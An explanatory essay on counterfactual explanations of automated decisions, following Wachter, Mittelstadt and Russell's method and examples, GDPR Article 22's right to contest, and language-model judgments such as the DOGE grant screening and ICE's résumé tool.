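# Counterfactual explanations and the contestability of automated decisions

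## Automated decisions, counterfactual statements and the right to contest

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is a statement that the decision would have been different if certain facts about the person had been different. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give such a statement to everyone who is subject to an automated decision, whether or not the decision is favourable. In their leading example, a lender tells a loan applicant that it refused her because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her a loan if her income had been £45,000.

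The input in this example is the applicant's income and whatever else the lender's system receives about her from the lender's records. The output is either a decision or a score that the lender turns into a decision with a cut-off. If only her income varies, the decision changes from a refusal to an offer at some figure above £30,000. That figure marks the decision boundary, the line in the space of possible inputs where the decision changes. If the system also considers existing debt, an applicant who owes little might cross the boundary at £40,000, and one who owes a great deal only at £55,000. Real systems may use hundreds of variables, too many for anyone to draw the boundary on paper, but it still separates the inputs that lead to different decisions.

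A counterfactual explanation is valid if the stated change to the input would change the system's output. If *f* is the system, *x* is the applicant's actual input, *x′* is the altered input and *f(x)* = refuse, the explanation is valid when *f(x′)* = offer. An explanation naming £60,000 would be as valid as one naming £45,000, provided that a higher income never counts against an applicant. The minimal counterfactual is the valid one closest to the original input. If £45,000 is minimal, an income of £44,000 would still have led to a refusal. The lender's sentence shows only that the boundary is above £30,000 and no higher than £45,000, so it does not establish that £45,000 is minimal.

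Finding the closest input requires a distance measure, a rule that gives a number for how far apart two inputs are. The rule is trivial when income is the only variable. When debt is included, someone has to decide whether £5,000 more income is a larger or smaller change than £3,000 less debt, and different answers can yield different minimal counterfactuals for the same person. Wachter and colleagues find the closest input by solving an optimisation problem. They recommend that organisations often give several counterfactuals, because several different changes may each be enough to alter the decision.

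They call the result of the smallest change the "closest possible world", a term from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactual statements by comparing the actual world with similar ones. Their method is simpler than the term suggests, because it changes the chosen values directly and needs no theory of what causes what. The sentence about £45,000 therefore describes what the system would return if one number on the form were different. It leaves open how the applicant could earn £15,000 more and what else in her life would change if she did.

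Most earlier methods for explaining machine learning were meant to convey the internal state of an algorithm, which in modern systems can consist of millions of interlocking variables. A counterfactual explanation describes only how the output depends on facts outside the algorithm. A loan applicant needs no mathematics to understand it, and the lender can provide it without publishing its model.

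### Understanding, contesting and recourse

The 2017 paper names three purposes an explanation might serve. It might help the refused applicant understand the decision. It might help her contest it, which means demanding that the lender review, correct or revoke the refusal. Or it might help her change her circumstances to get a better decision next time, which the literature calls recourse. Contestability is the degree to which a person affected by a decision can contest it with some prospect of success.

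The sentence about £45,000 partly explains the decision to the applicant. She learns that her income mattered and roughly how far short it fell, but not why the lender's model gives income the weight it does, or whether a smaller debt would also have changed the decision.

To contest the refusal, she has to compare the £30,000 with something outside the system. Suppose she was earning £46,000 and the lender's record left out a second job. She knows from the explanation which entry to check, and she can base her complaint on her payslips. Wachter and colleagues use much the same case, in which an applicant who learns that low income led to the refusal can object that the data about her finances are inaccurate or incomplete. If she suspects instead that the lender broke its own lending rules, or relied on a fact that the law bars it from using, she needs the rules, which she cannot work out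 from the £45,000 figure.

Recourse requires information about the future. If her record is correct, an applicant will want to know whether she can reach an income of £45,000, whether paying off a debt would be easier, and whether the lender will still be using the same model when she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals are useful for recourse when models change little over time, or when a lender freezes the model for a given applicant. They concede that a rise in income that comes with a career change may also change other variables, so that the applicant doesn't receive the promised offer.

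Contesting a decision and seeking recourse are easy to confuse because the same number appears in both. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan in January and says it would have approved her if she earned £45,000. If her pay rises to £45,000 in March, she has a good reason to apply again but no argument that the January refusal was mistaken. She would have that argument, without any change in her circumstances, if her January payslips showed that she was already earning £46,000.

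### What Article 22 protects

European law sets out the right to contest in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The article's first paragraph, reproduced in The DPO Centre's *Article 22*, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that produces legal effects concerning her or "similarly significantly affects" her. The word "solely" limits the article's scope. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with such effects, so the loan falls within the article if no person at the lender took part.

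The second paragraph allows such decisions where they are necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, where EU or national law authorises them, or where the person has given explicit consent. A lender would normally rely on the contract or on consent. In either case, the third paragraph requires it to provide safeguards that at least allow the applicant to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where EU or national law authorises the decision, that law must itself lay down suitable safeguards. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, says that these should include at least the same three.

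A fourth paragraph restricts the use of what the regulation calls special categories of data, including data on health, religion and ethnic origin. Decisions under the three exceptions may not rest on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest permits it, and then only with further safeguards. Health, religion and ethnic origin are examples of inadmissible features, which are facts about a person that a decision may not lawfully or properly depend on.

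The article does not define what any of the three safeguards requires. For human intervention, PANELFIT asks for a reviewer with the authority and capability to change the decision, who assesses all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant submits. Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the right to contest requires more than either human intervention or a general objection to the outcome, and treats it as the apex of the tools the regulation gives people against automated decisions.

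As Wachter and colleagues observed, the text also leaves unclear whether an applicant must invoke all three safeguards together or can invoke them separately. If she must invoke them together, a person will probably take part in the new decision, perhaps considering the algorithm's assessment. The new decision may then no longer be "solely" automated, in which case Article 22 would not protect her against it. If she can invoke them separately, she may contest the refusal and receive a second one from the same system with no human involved, which she can contest again.

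*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) sets out two competing interpretations of Article 22, as a prohibition or as a right of the individual. If it is a prohibition, a lender must refrain from fully automated refusals unless an exception applies. If it is a right, the lender may go ahead until an applicant objects. Article 22 itself does not oblige the lender to provide a counterfactual explanation under either interpretation; the lender's duties to inform applicants come from Articles 13 to 15.

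### How a language model produces a judgment

The system in the loan example takes numbers from fixed fields. Organisations now also get decisions and scores from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by continuing the text they receive. A language-model judgment is a decision or score that such a model produces about a case, based on a written file and instructions.

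Someone first writes instructions that give the question, the criteria and the form the answer should take. Software then combines these with a file, such as a résumé or a loan application, to form the prompt, which is the whole text that the model receives.

In 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to sort grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. A lawsuit has made their instructions public. According to Fortune (2026), they asked ChatGPT of each grant description, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. A prompt for screening job applicants can have the same form.

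The grant holders' side contested the cancellations and won. In May 2026 a federal judge ordered the government to rescind its termination letters, though not to pay out the money at once, as Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reported. The order covered more than 1,400 grants, according to a law firm's summary, Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*. PBS reported that the judge found, among other things, that cancelling grants because of DEI was unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination. On that ground, it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT sorted any particular description correctly, because the fault lay in the criterion, which the prompts stated explicitly.

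A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Starting from the prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. A "No" at the start of an answer is therefore the result of a random draw in which "Yes" may also have been possible. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reach a verdict. Each token of that reasoning is also drawn at random, and the probabilities for the verdict depend on those earlier draws.

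Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If the model assigns token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that for some applicant, at a temperature of 1, "No" has a probability of 0.70 and "Yes" 0.30, and that nothing else has a chance worth counting. About thirty runs in a hundred on the identical file would then come out in her favour. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "No" rises to about 0.84, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to about 0.60. As the temperature approaches zero, the likelier word comes up practically every time.

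The probabilities also depend on the model version, meaning the particular set of trained numerical weights behind a product's name. Developers replace versions from time to time, and OpenAI, for example, issued several dated releases under the name GPT-4. A new version can assign different probabilities to the same prompt. Someone checking whether a counterfactual about a past judgment is valid would therefore want the original instructions, temperature and version as well as the applicant's file. Even with all of these, a single run produces only one of the possible outputs.

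Language models already assess people in this way. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes an inventory of AI uses that the US Department of Homeland Security published in January 2026. The inventory lists an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" that the department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using that month to review résumés and score candidates with GPT-4. The tool is labeled high-impact, which under US government rules means that its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring protocol were still unfinished.

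The GDPR does not govern how an American agency recruits at home, but a European employer with a similar tool would have to ask whether its rejections rest "solely" on the score. Companies that sell such tools tend to stress the human role. HireVue, for example, says that a human recruiter always makes the final decision, according to Money Talks News' *It's a 'Paradox'*. If the recruiter weighs every candidate, Article 22 does not apply, and rejected candidates cannot rely on its right to contest. If the recruiter only opens the files above a certain score, it is hard to see how a human has made any decision about the candidates below it.

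## How Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell compute a counterfactual explanation

### From a condition on knowledge to a search

Wachter and colleagues take the form of their explanation from epistemology. Epistemologists ask what a person S needs, beyond a true belief, to know a proposition p. One proposal is the sensitivity condition, which requires that S would not believe p if p were false. Robert Nozick gave the best-known version in 1981. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states the condition in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. S must not believe p in the closest world where p is false. A traveller who takes a mirage for water fails the condition even if there is water at that spot, because she would have believed this without any water there.

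Wachter and colleagues add a second proposition, q, to the condition, so that it becomes "if q were false, S would not believe p." S is now the decision system, p is its output, and q is a fact in the input, such as an income of £30,000. The system's "belief" is the score or decision it returns.

Applied to a loan, the original condition would test whether the lender's system tracks the truth, meaning that it would not rate the applicant a bad risk if she were in fact a good one. The adapted statement requires only that the rating would change if the recorded income changed, which can be true even of a system whose ratings are mostly wrong.

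The adaptation also avoids a dispute about the original condition. Most epistemologists now reject that condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, mainly because it leads to verdicts that are hard to accept together. Under the condition, a man can know that he has hands but cannot know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. The objection applies to a theory of knowledge, and Wachter and colleagues do not claim that a credit-scoring system has knowledge.

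The phrase "closest possible world" comes from David Lewis's analysis of counterfactuals. In this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true, roughly, when C holds in all the possible worlds where A is true that are most similar to the actual one. Lewis reasons from a change to what would follow from it. Wachter and colleagues work in the opposite direction, looking for the nearest change that produces the outcome the applicant wanted.

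Philosophers have found it hard to say what must stay the same in the most similar world. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, but only if it was dry and there was oxygen in the room, and nobody has found an easy way to list all such conditions. The computed version avoids this problem because every other entry on the form stays the same and a formula calculates similarity. As with ordinary counterfactuals, a further change can make a true one false. A system that would have accepted an applicant at £45,000 might still have rejected them at £45,000 with twice the debt.

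### Why the method needs no causal model

Holding every other entry constant treats the variables as independent, although an applicant's income, working hours and savings tend to change together. Wachter and colleagues call this assumption naive but defend it on two grounds.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give two reasons for computing counterfactuals without a causal model. First, they argue that one important use of a counterfactual is to guide a person who is checking her data for errors. A clerk who mistypes an income does not change the recorded age, so it is reasonable to assume that errors in different variables are independent, even when the variables themselves are related. Second, an accurate causal model is difficult to build and even harder to explain to a lay audience, and they think it may be irrelevant to the purpose. They allow that experts might want one, such as doctors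 choosing which treatment would move a patient out of a risk group.

The defence works better for correcting a record than for recourse, where the applicant has to make the change herself. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues that how useful such explanations are depends on easily overlooked assumptions, including that a recommended change in the data clearly corresponds to a real-world action.

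### The search formula

The computation borrows its machinery from the training of neural networks. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetical operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a developer collects past cases *xᵢ* with known answers *yᵢ* and looks for the weights *w* that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(*f_w*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*) + ρ(*w*),

where ℓ measures the error on each case and ρ discourages extreme weights. The cases stay fixed while the weights vary. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues fix the weights and vary the case:

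min over *x′*, max over λ:  λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the person's actual input and *x′* is the altered input that the search adjusts.
- *f*(*x′*) is the score that the trained system returns for the altered input.
- *y′* is the score wanted, for example the cut-off above which the lender makes an offer.
- *d*(*x*, *x′*) is the distance measure.
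- λ is a positive number that sets how heavily a missed target counts against closeness.

The weights stay fixed because changing them would produce an explanation of a different system from the one that made the decision. A lender that retrains its model every month therefore has to compute the counterfactual when it makes the decision, or keep a copy of the old model to compute it later. Wachter and colleagues mention both possibilities.

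Maximising over λ makes the target compulsory. If an altered input misses the target, the squared term is positive and the whole quantity grows without limit as λ increases. If the input hits the target exactly, the squared term is zero and λ has no effect. The minimisation therefore selects the input closest to the original among those that hit the target, which is the minimal counterfactual.

A computer cannot raise λ to infinity, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell solve for *x′* at one value of λ, then raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and a lender's score depends on income alone, rising in a straight line from −1 at £30,000 to 0 at £45,000, where offers begin. Let the distance be the square of the change in income, measured in units of £15,000. At λ = 1 the solution is £37,500, because beyond that point each further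 pound adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. At λ = 9 the solution is £43,500, and at λ = 99 it is £44,850. It approaches £45,000 but never reaches it. An applicant with £44,850 would still be refused, so before sending out a figure the lender would have to round it up and run the system on the rounded value to check that the counterfactual is valid.

With hundreds of variables, people cannot read off the best *x′* in this way. The software calculates how the output would respond to a slight change in each variable, takes a small step in the most promising direction, and repeats. Wachter and colleagues use a standard training algorithm called ADAM and report that any optimiser able to train the network seems to work equally well. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where no small step brings an improvement even though a better point exists further away.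 The researchers therefore run the search several times from different random starting values of *x′* and keep the best result.

The runs that ended at other minima are also useful. One may have reached the target through a higher income and another through a smaller debt, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest giving people these different minima as a varied set of counterfactuals. However, this variety arises by chance. The formula doesn't ensure that two runs end in different places, or that any run finds the change that matters most to the applicant.

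### The law-school example

The first demonstration uses data on American law students. A small neural network predicts a student's average grade in the first year of law school from race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe the network as having two hidden layers of 20 units each and 941 weights in total. (With three inputs, two such layers would have 521 weights and three would have 941, so one of the figures is probably a slip.) The predictions are scaled so that the average student scores 0, and the search looks for what would have to change for a given student's predicted score to be 0.

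The first student in the version that the authors posted online in 2017 has an exam score of 30.5, a grade average of 3.3 and a prediction of −0.19, a little below average. The search returned different answers for him or her under different settings:

| Setting | Race | Exam | Grade average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 0 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Unscaled distance, race free to take any value | −0.65 | 30.7 | 3.7 |
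| Unscaled distance, race restricted to 0 or 1 | 0 | 31.2 | 4.4 |
| Distance scaled by standard deviation | 0 | 33.0 | 3.3 |

Race in these data is a label coded as 0 or 1, so a value of −0.65 is meaningless. The search produced it because the network accepts any number as the race input. Restricting race to the range between 0 and 1 would not have been enough, because the search gave two other students values of 0.49 and 0.53. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer of the two results.

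That approach takes little computation for a single label, but twenty yes-or-no variables would produce more than a million combinations to run. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, replaced it with integer programming, a family of methods for optimising over whole-number choices. His search guarantees that every answer corresponds to a possible entry in the data, avoids trying all the combinations, and can generate deliberately different counterfactuals for the same person.

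Restricting race did not fix the grade average, which rose to 4.4, above the usual American maximum of 4.0. This happened because Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, which counts one exam point the same as one grade point. Exam scores range over dozens of points and grade averages over only a few, so a change of 1.1 in the grade average adds little to the distance even though it is very large in practice. The answer with the 4.4 average is √(0.7² + 1.1²), or about 1.3, from the student's actual data. Raising the exam score to 33.0 and leaving the grades alone gives a distance of 2.5, so the search did not return that answer.

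Scaling corrects this by dividing each change by the standard deviation of that variable, a measure of how widely people differ on it. If the standard deviation were 5 for exam scores and 0.4 for grade averages, changing the exam score alone would have a distance of 0.5, and the answer with the 4.4 average would have a distance of about 2.75. With scaling, the search returned an exam score of 33.0 for the first student and left their grades and race unchanged. Across the four students shown, it changed only one grade average, from 3.9 to 3.8.

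The network makes the same prediction for an exam score of 31.2 with an average of 4.4 as for an exam score of 33.0 with an average of 3.3. Both counterfactuals are valid, and which one is minimal depends only on the distance measure. A lender or university that chooses the measure therefore also chooses, within limits, which facts its explanations mention.

### What changed in the journal version

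Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell revised both the method and the examples before the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* published the paper in May 2018. In the abstract, they replaced "the closest possible world" with a "close possible world" and allowed for different choices of nearby worlds.

The preferred distance measure is new as well. It is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute sizes of the changes without squaring them, with each change divided by the variable's median absolute deviation:

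*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MADₖ.

The median absolute deviation is the median distance between each person's value and the variable's median. For five people earning £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £500,000, the median is £30,000 and the median absolute deviation is £5,000. The standard deviation is about £189,000, almost entirely because of the £500,000 income, and dividing by it would make a £15,000 rise look negligible.

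Dropping the squares makes the counterfactuals sparse, meaning that they change few variables. Suppose two variables matter equally and the target requires two units of change in total. Squared distance is 2 if each variable changes by one unit and 4 if one variable changes by two, so minimizing it spreads the change across both. Manhattan distance is 2 either way, and as soon as one variable has slightly more effect per unit, changing only that variable gives the smallest distance. The journal version's results fit this pattern. Minimizing scaled Euclidean distance still changed most of the grade averages by a tenth or two, while minimizing weighted Manhattan distance changed none.

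Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also connect Manhattan distance with errors in the record. Using this distance corresponds to assuming that errors are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error of size *e* falls in proportion to exp(−|*e*|/*b*), where *b* is the typical size for that variable. The probability of several errors occurring together then falls as the sum of their |*e*|/*b* grows, and this sum is a Manhattan distance in which each variable has weight 1/*b*. With these weights, the minimal counterfactual is the most probable set of errors that would account for the difference between the actual output and the one the person wanted. Someone who wants to contest a decision by finding a mistake in her data could start by checking the values that this counterfactual changes.

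The results on race changed most. All four students in the 2017 version had the race value 0, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote that after scaling "the effects of race are relatively small". The journal version shows five students, two of whom have the value 1, which they describe as black. The counterfactuals for both black students include a change of race. One of these students had an exam score of 28.0 and a prediction of −0.77, and the explanation is that the prediction would have been average if the student had been white and had scored 33.5. The three white students' counterfactuals change only the exam score. In the journal version, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell conclude that the output depends on race, which is often a legally protected attribute.

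If race made no difference to the output, changing it would add to the distance and gain nothing, so the minimal counterfactual would leave it alone. A counterfactual that changes race therefore shows that the network responds to race, provided the search has really found the minimum. But the network could take race into account for everyone and still leave it unchanged in the three white students' counterfactuals, because for them changing the exam score was the shorter way to bring the output to 0. The first version had shown only students with the value 0 for race, and its reassuring remark about race rested on them. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias.

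Whether race appears in an explanation also depends on how much a change of race adds to the distance. If more than half the people in the data share one racial label, the median absolute deviation for race is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Whoever runs the search then has to choose the weight for a change of race by some other rule. A large enough weight would keep race out of every explanation that could be given without it, even though the network used this inadmissible feature.

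### The diabetes example

In the second demonstration, which has more variables, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a network of similar design on medical data about women of the Pima, a Native American people. The network scored each woman's risk of diabetes from 0 to 1, and they asked what would have to be different for a given woman to score 0.5. They used Manhattan distance to keep the answers short, and limited each variable to the range found in the training data.

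In the published examples, one woman would have had a score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose test had been 154.3, and another if hers had been 169.5. A third would have needed two changes to reach that score, a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. The target was 0.5, and a score of 0.51 is what one would expect from a search that stops when it is close enough. Wachter and colleagues compare these counterfactuals to the rules of thumb that doctors already give patients, such as a body mass index above which the risk to health rises. Unlike those rules, a counterfactual takes account of the patient's other measurements, so two women can receive different thresholds for the same variable.

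The journal version has eight input variables instead of ten and describes the distance as weighted by median absolute deviation, where the 2017 version mentioned only plain Manhattan distance. The three answers are identical to the last decimal in both versions. Changing the weights would normally change at least some of the answers, so the most likely explanation is that the authors used the weighting from the start and described it only later.

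### Adversarial perturbations and the limits of the method

Computer scientists had already spent several years solving almost the same problem to find adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, usually an image, that make a system classify it wrongly. DeepFool, a method from 2016, defines a perturbation as the smallest change that alters the classification. Wachter and colleagues call this a counterfactual by a different name. They see the resemblance as an advantage because many of the techniques for finding perturbations can also find counterfactuals quickly, even in very large networks.

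The resemblance also shows that a valid counterfactual can fail to explain a decision. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, and a perturbation that alters most of them by amounts too small to see may make the system label a picture of a dog as something else. A list of the altered pixel values would be a valid counterfactual, perhaps even a minimal one, but it would not explain why the system had recognised a dog. Wachter and colleagues blame this partly on the distance measures used to generate such perturbations, which favour tiny changes to many variables.

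Their other, informal diagnosis is that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. No camera would have produced them, so the system's behaviour on them is little evidence of its behaviour on photographs. They conclude that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original input. They state that further research is needed before anyone can rely on counterfactuals as explanations for images and other inputs with many variables and a tight structure. Written text also fits that description. Unrealistic counterfactuals are much less likely for a loan form with a dozen fields, although the grade average of 4.4 shows that they can occur with only three variables.

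Later authors have disagreed about how similar counterfactuals and adversarial examples are. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they are formally distinct. An adversarial example has to make the system wrong, whereas a counterfactual may describe an applicant whom the lender would be right to accept. They also differ in how strictly they must stay close to the original input. He nevertheless expects the two fields to merge increasingly as they find more uses in common.

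*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) compares the algorithms that generate counterfactual explanations with those that generate adversarial examples. It derives conditions under which methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and limits on how much their results can differ in other cases. Two of the equivalent methods search only among realistic inputs, as Wachter and colleagues had recommended, so that restriction alone is not enough to distinguish an explanation from an attack. The paper ends with the question of whether people want counterfactual explanations to resemble adversarial examples.

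## Their case that counterfactuals help people contest decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and Article 16 gives them a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. But Wachter and colleagues read the regulation as not requiring an organisation to tell a person which of her records most influenced a decision. The organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about her. If she suspects an error but doesn't know where it is, she has to check them all. Checking 20,000 items at a minute each would take more than 330 hours.

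A counterfactual explanation identifies a few values that, if different, would have changed the decision. The person affected can check those values first, which shortens the search for errors. If one is wrong, they have a specific ground for a challenge. Wachter and colleagues call this "a guided audit of the data".

The applicant whose second job was missing from the lender's record earned £46,000, but the record showed £30,000. Missing entries are especially hard to notice in a long file. The £45,000 in the explanation gives her a reason to check the income entry and suggests that the mistake mattered, since her true income is above that figure. She can send her payslips and ask the lender to run the same system again with the correct income.

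If her payslips showed £38,000, she could still have the record corrected. But if £45,000 is the minimal counterfactual, the correction alone would not have changed the refusal, and she might decide that challenging it was not worth the trouble.

The lender still has to run the system again, because a true income above the stated figure does not guarantee an offer. In an interview with the Oxford Internet Institute, Mittelstadt described a system that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000, would accept him at £35,000, and would refuse him again above £40,000 because of a change in tax bracket. If his payslips showed £42,000, he would have found an error in a record cited in the explanation, but the lender would still refuse him after correcting it.

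Besides wrong entries, Wachter and colleagues mention problematic inferences and other flaws in the algorithm's reasoning as possible grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose the lender never asked for the applicant's income and estimated it from her postcode. An explanation that included her "estimated income" would reveal the estimate, and she could dispute both the figure and the practice of guessing it.

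A single counterfactual may include only facts that are correct and that the person cannot change, even though changing some other item would also have led to a better outcome. The 2017 paper proposes giving people several different counterfactuals, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that one of them will point to an error in the person's data.

### Why the lender need not disclose its model

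The applicant with the second job accepts that lenders consider income but disputes the figure used for hers. She can settle that dispute with her payslips, however the model works. Wachter and colleagues accept that understanding why the system treats income as relevant may be desirable in its own right. They argue only that nobody needs this understanding to contest a decision based on the wrong income.

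They also doubt that a lender could provide it. The leading networks of the time chained together more than a thousand functions and had over ten million parameters, while human working memory holds around seven items. A law requiring organisations to explain such a network's logic to lay people might in effect ban many standard methods. In the Oxford Internet Institute interview, Russell asked what a person could do with an account of where a model's weights came from, even if she had one.

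Engineers often explain a complicated model with a simple one that approximates it near a particular input. An appendix to the 2017 paper shows how this can mislead. It approximates a curve in one variable with straight lines, fitted around the same point over ranges of different widths, and uses each line to find the value of the variable that would bring the score down to −10. One line gives −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Two others are flat and suggest that no score except 0 is possible. Another gives a value near 0.9, where the curve actually has a local peak. The counterfactual gives 2.15, where the curve does reach the target. The question suits counterfactuals, and the authors acknowledge that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the trend around the point. But an applicant with a wrong record is asking a similar question, whether a different value would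 have produced a different decision.

Keeping the model undisclosed also protects interests that organisations commonly cite against a right to explanation. The model's formula and weights may be trade secrets. A full account of the system might reveal personal data about the people whose records trained it. Applicants who knew exactly how the system worked could tailor their answers to get a loan the lender would otherwise have refused. A counterfactual discloses no other person's data and only a small part of how the output depends on the input.

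Wachter and colleagues' claims about secrecy and gaming depend on reasonable limits on how many counterfactuals an organisation has to provide. Suppose, for example, that a lender considers only income and debt, and its decision boundary is a straight line. It tells an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 that it would have accepted her if she had earned £45,000 or if she had owed £4,000. If both counterfactuals lie on the boundary, anyone who knows the boundary is straight can work out the whole line, on which each extra pound of debt requires £2.50 more income. With twelve variables and a flat boundary, twelve suitable counterfactuals would be enough, though a curved boundary would require many more.

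The condition conflicts with the recommendation to give people several counterfactuals. Each additional counterfactual makes an applicant more likely to find the faulty entry, but also reveals a little more of the model. The paper doesn't propose how many to give.

### What happens after a challenge

A person who contests a decision may want the organisation to withdraw it, as if no decision had been made, or to replace it with a better one. Because Article 22 leaves open whether people must invoke its three safeguards together, Wachter and colleagues describe four ways an organisation might reach the new decision. They differ in whether an explanation of the original decision can affect the result and whether Article 22 also protects the person against the new decision.

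| Who makes the new decision | Can an explanation affect it? | Does Article 22 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person who disregards the algorithm's output | No | No |
| A person who considers the algorithm's assessment, the applicant's objections or both | Yes | No |
| The algorithm, while a person monitors the data and the processing | Yes | Yes |
| The algorithm alone | Yes | Yes |

If a person makes a new decision, the authors think an explanation may inform the applicant but has no practical effect, because the reviewer ignores the algorithm's suggestion. This seems too strict, since the reviewer still needs information about the applicant and may take it from the same faulty record. An applicant who has learned from a counterfactual that her income entry is wrong can correct it before the reviewer reads it.

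If the reviewer considers the algorithm's assessment, the applicant can show that it used an income of £30,000 that she never had. A person monitoring the algorithm can correct the entry and run the system again.

If the algorithm alone reconsiders the application, and it always gives the same output for the same input, it will repeat the refusal unless the input changes. The applicant therefore has to get an entry corrected, and a counterfactual can show her which one to check. An objection to the lender's criteria is much less likely to succeed, because no person considers it. She may contest the second refusal too, although Wachter and colleagues note that if an employee passes on the result, the lender might argue that the decision was no longer solely automated.

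They do not predict which of these procedures organisations will adopt. They suggest that letting people invoke the safeguards separately may be most sensible, since someone who misunderstands a decision may want to speak to a person without starting a challenge that could be costly or have little chance of success.

### Unconditional explanations

Wachter and colleagues propose that organisations give a counterfactual to anyone who asks, whether the decision was favourable or unfavourable, even if a person took part in it or it had no legal or similarly significant effect. These explanations, which they call unconditional, would not depend on the conditions in Article 22. They argue that a person's wish to understand, contest or improve on a decision does not depend on how the regulation defines automated decision-making, and they would rather organisations start now than wait years for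 courts to settle the definitions.

The proposal widens access to explanations but leaves the right to contest decisions unchanged. If a recruiter rejected a job applicant after reading her score, she would receive a counterfactual, even though the recruiter's involvement might put the decision outside Article 22. She could use the counterfactual to find an error in her file and have the record corrected under Article 16. But if the decision did fall outside Article 22, she would have no right under that article to make the employer reconsider.

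An organisation could send counterfactuals with its decisions or produce them when an individual or a trusted auditor asks. Wachter and colleagues prefer to automate the work, for example with "auditing APIs". An API lets one piece of software send requests to another. A person, or an auditor acting for her, could use it to ask for counterfactuals, or perhaps to compute them directly by submitting altered inputs. The organisation's terms of service would have to permit this, and Wachter and colleagues leave open who would pay for it.

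They note that their method is compatible with an earlier proposal by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale to let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect. Such a tool would suit the applicant with the second job even better than the sentence about £45,000, because she could enter £46,000 and see whether the system made an offer. But unlimited queries would also let an outsider map the decision boundary.

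Any such check has to use the model that made the decision. Computing counterfactuals when each decision is made may be too expensive. Organisations that don't do so would therefore have to keep what the paper calls audit logs, which record the state of the model at the time of each decision.

Wachter and colleagues also discuss models "artificially frozen" for an individual, but in connection with recourse. A frozen model is used to make a later decision, unlike an audit log, which lets someone re-examine an old one. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in January, tells her that she needs an income of £45,000 and freezes that month's model for her. If she earns that much by October, the lender will assess her with the January model even if its current one requires £50,000. Alternatively, the lender could promise by contract to make the loan if she meets the stated terms within a fixed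 period.

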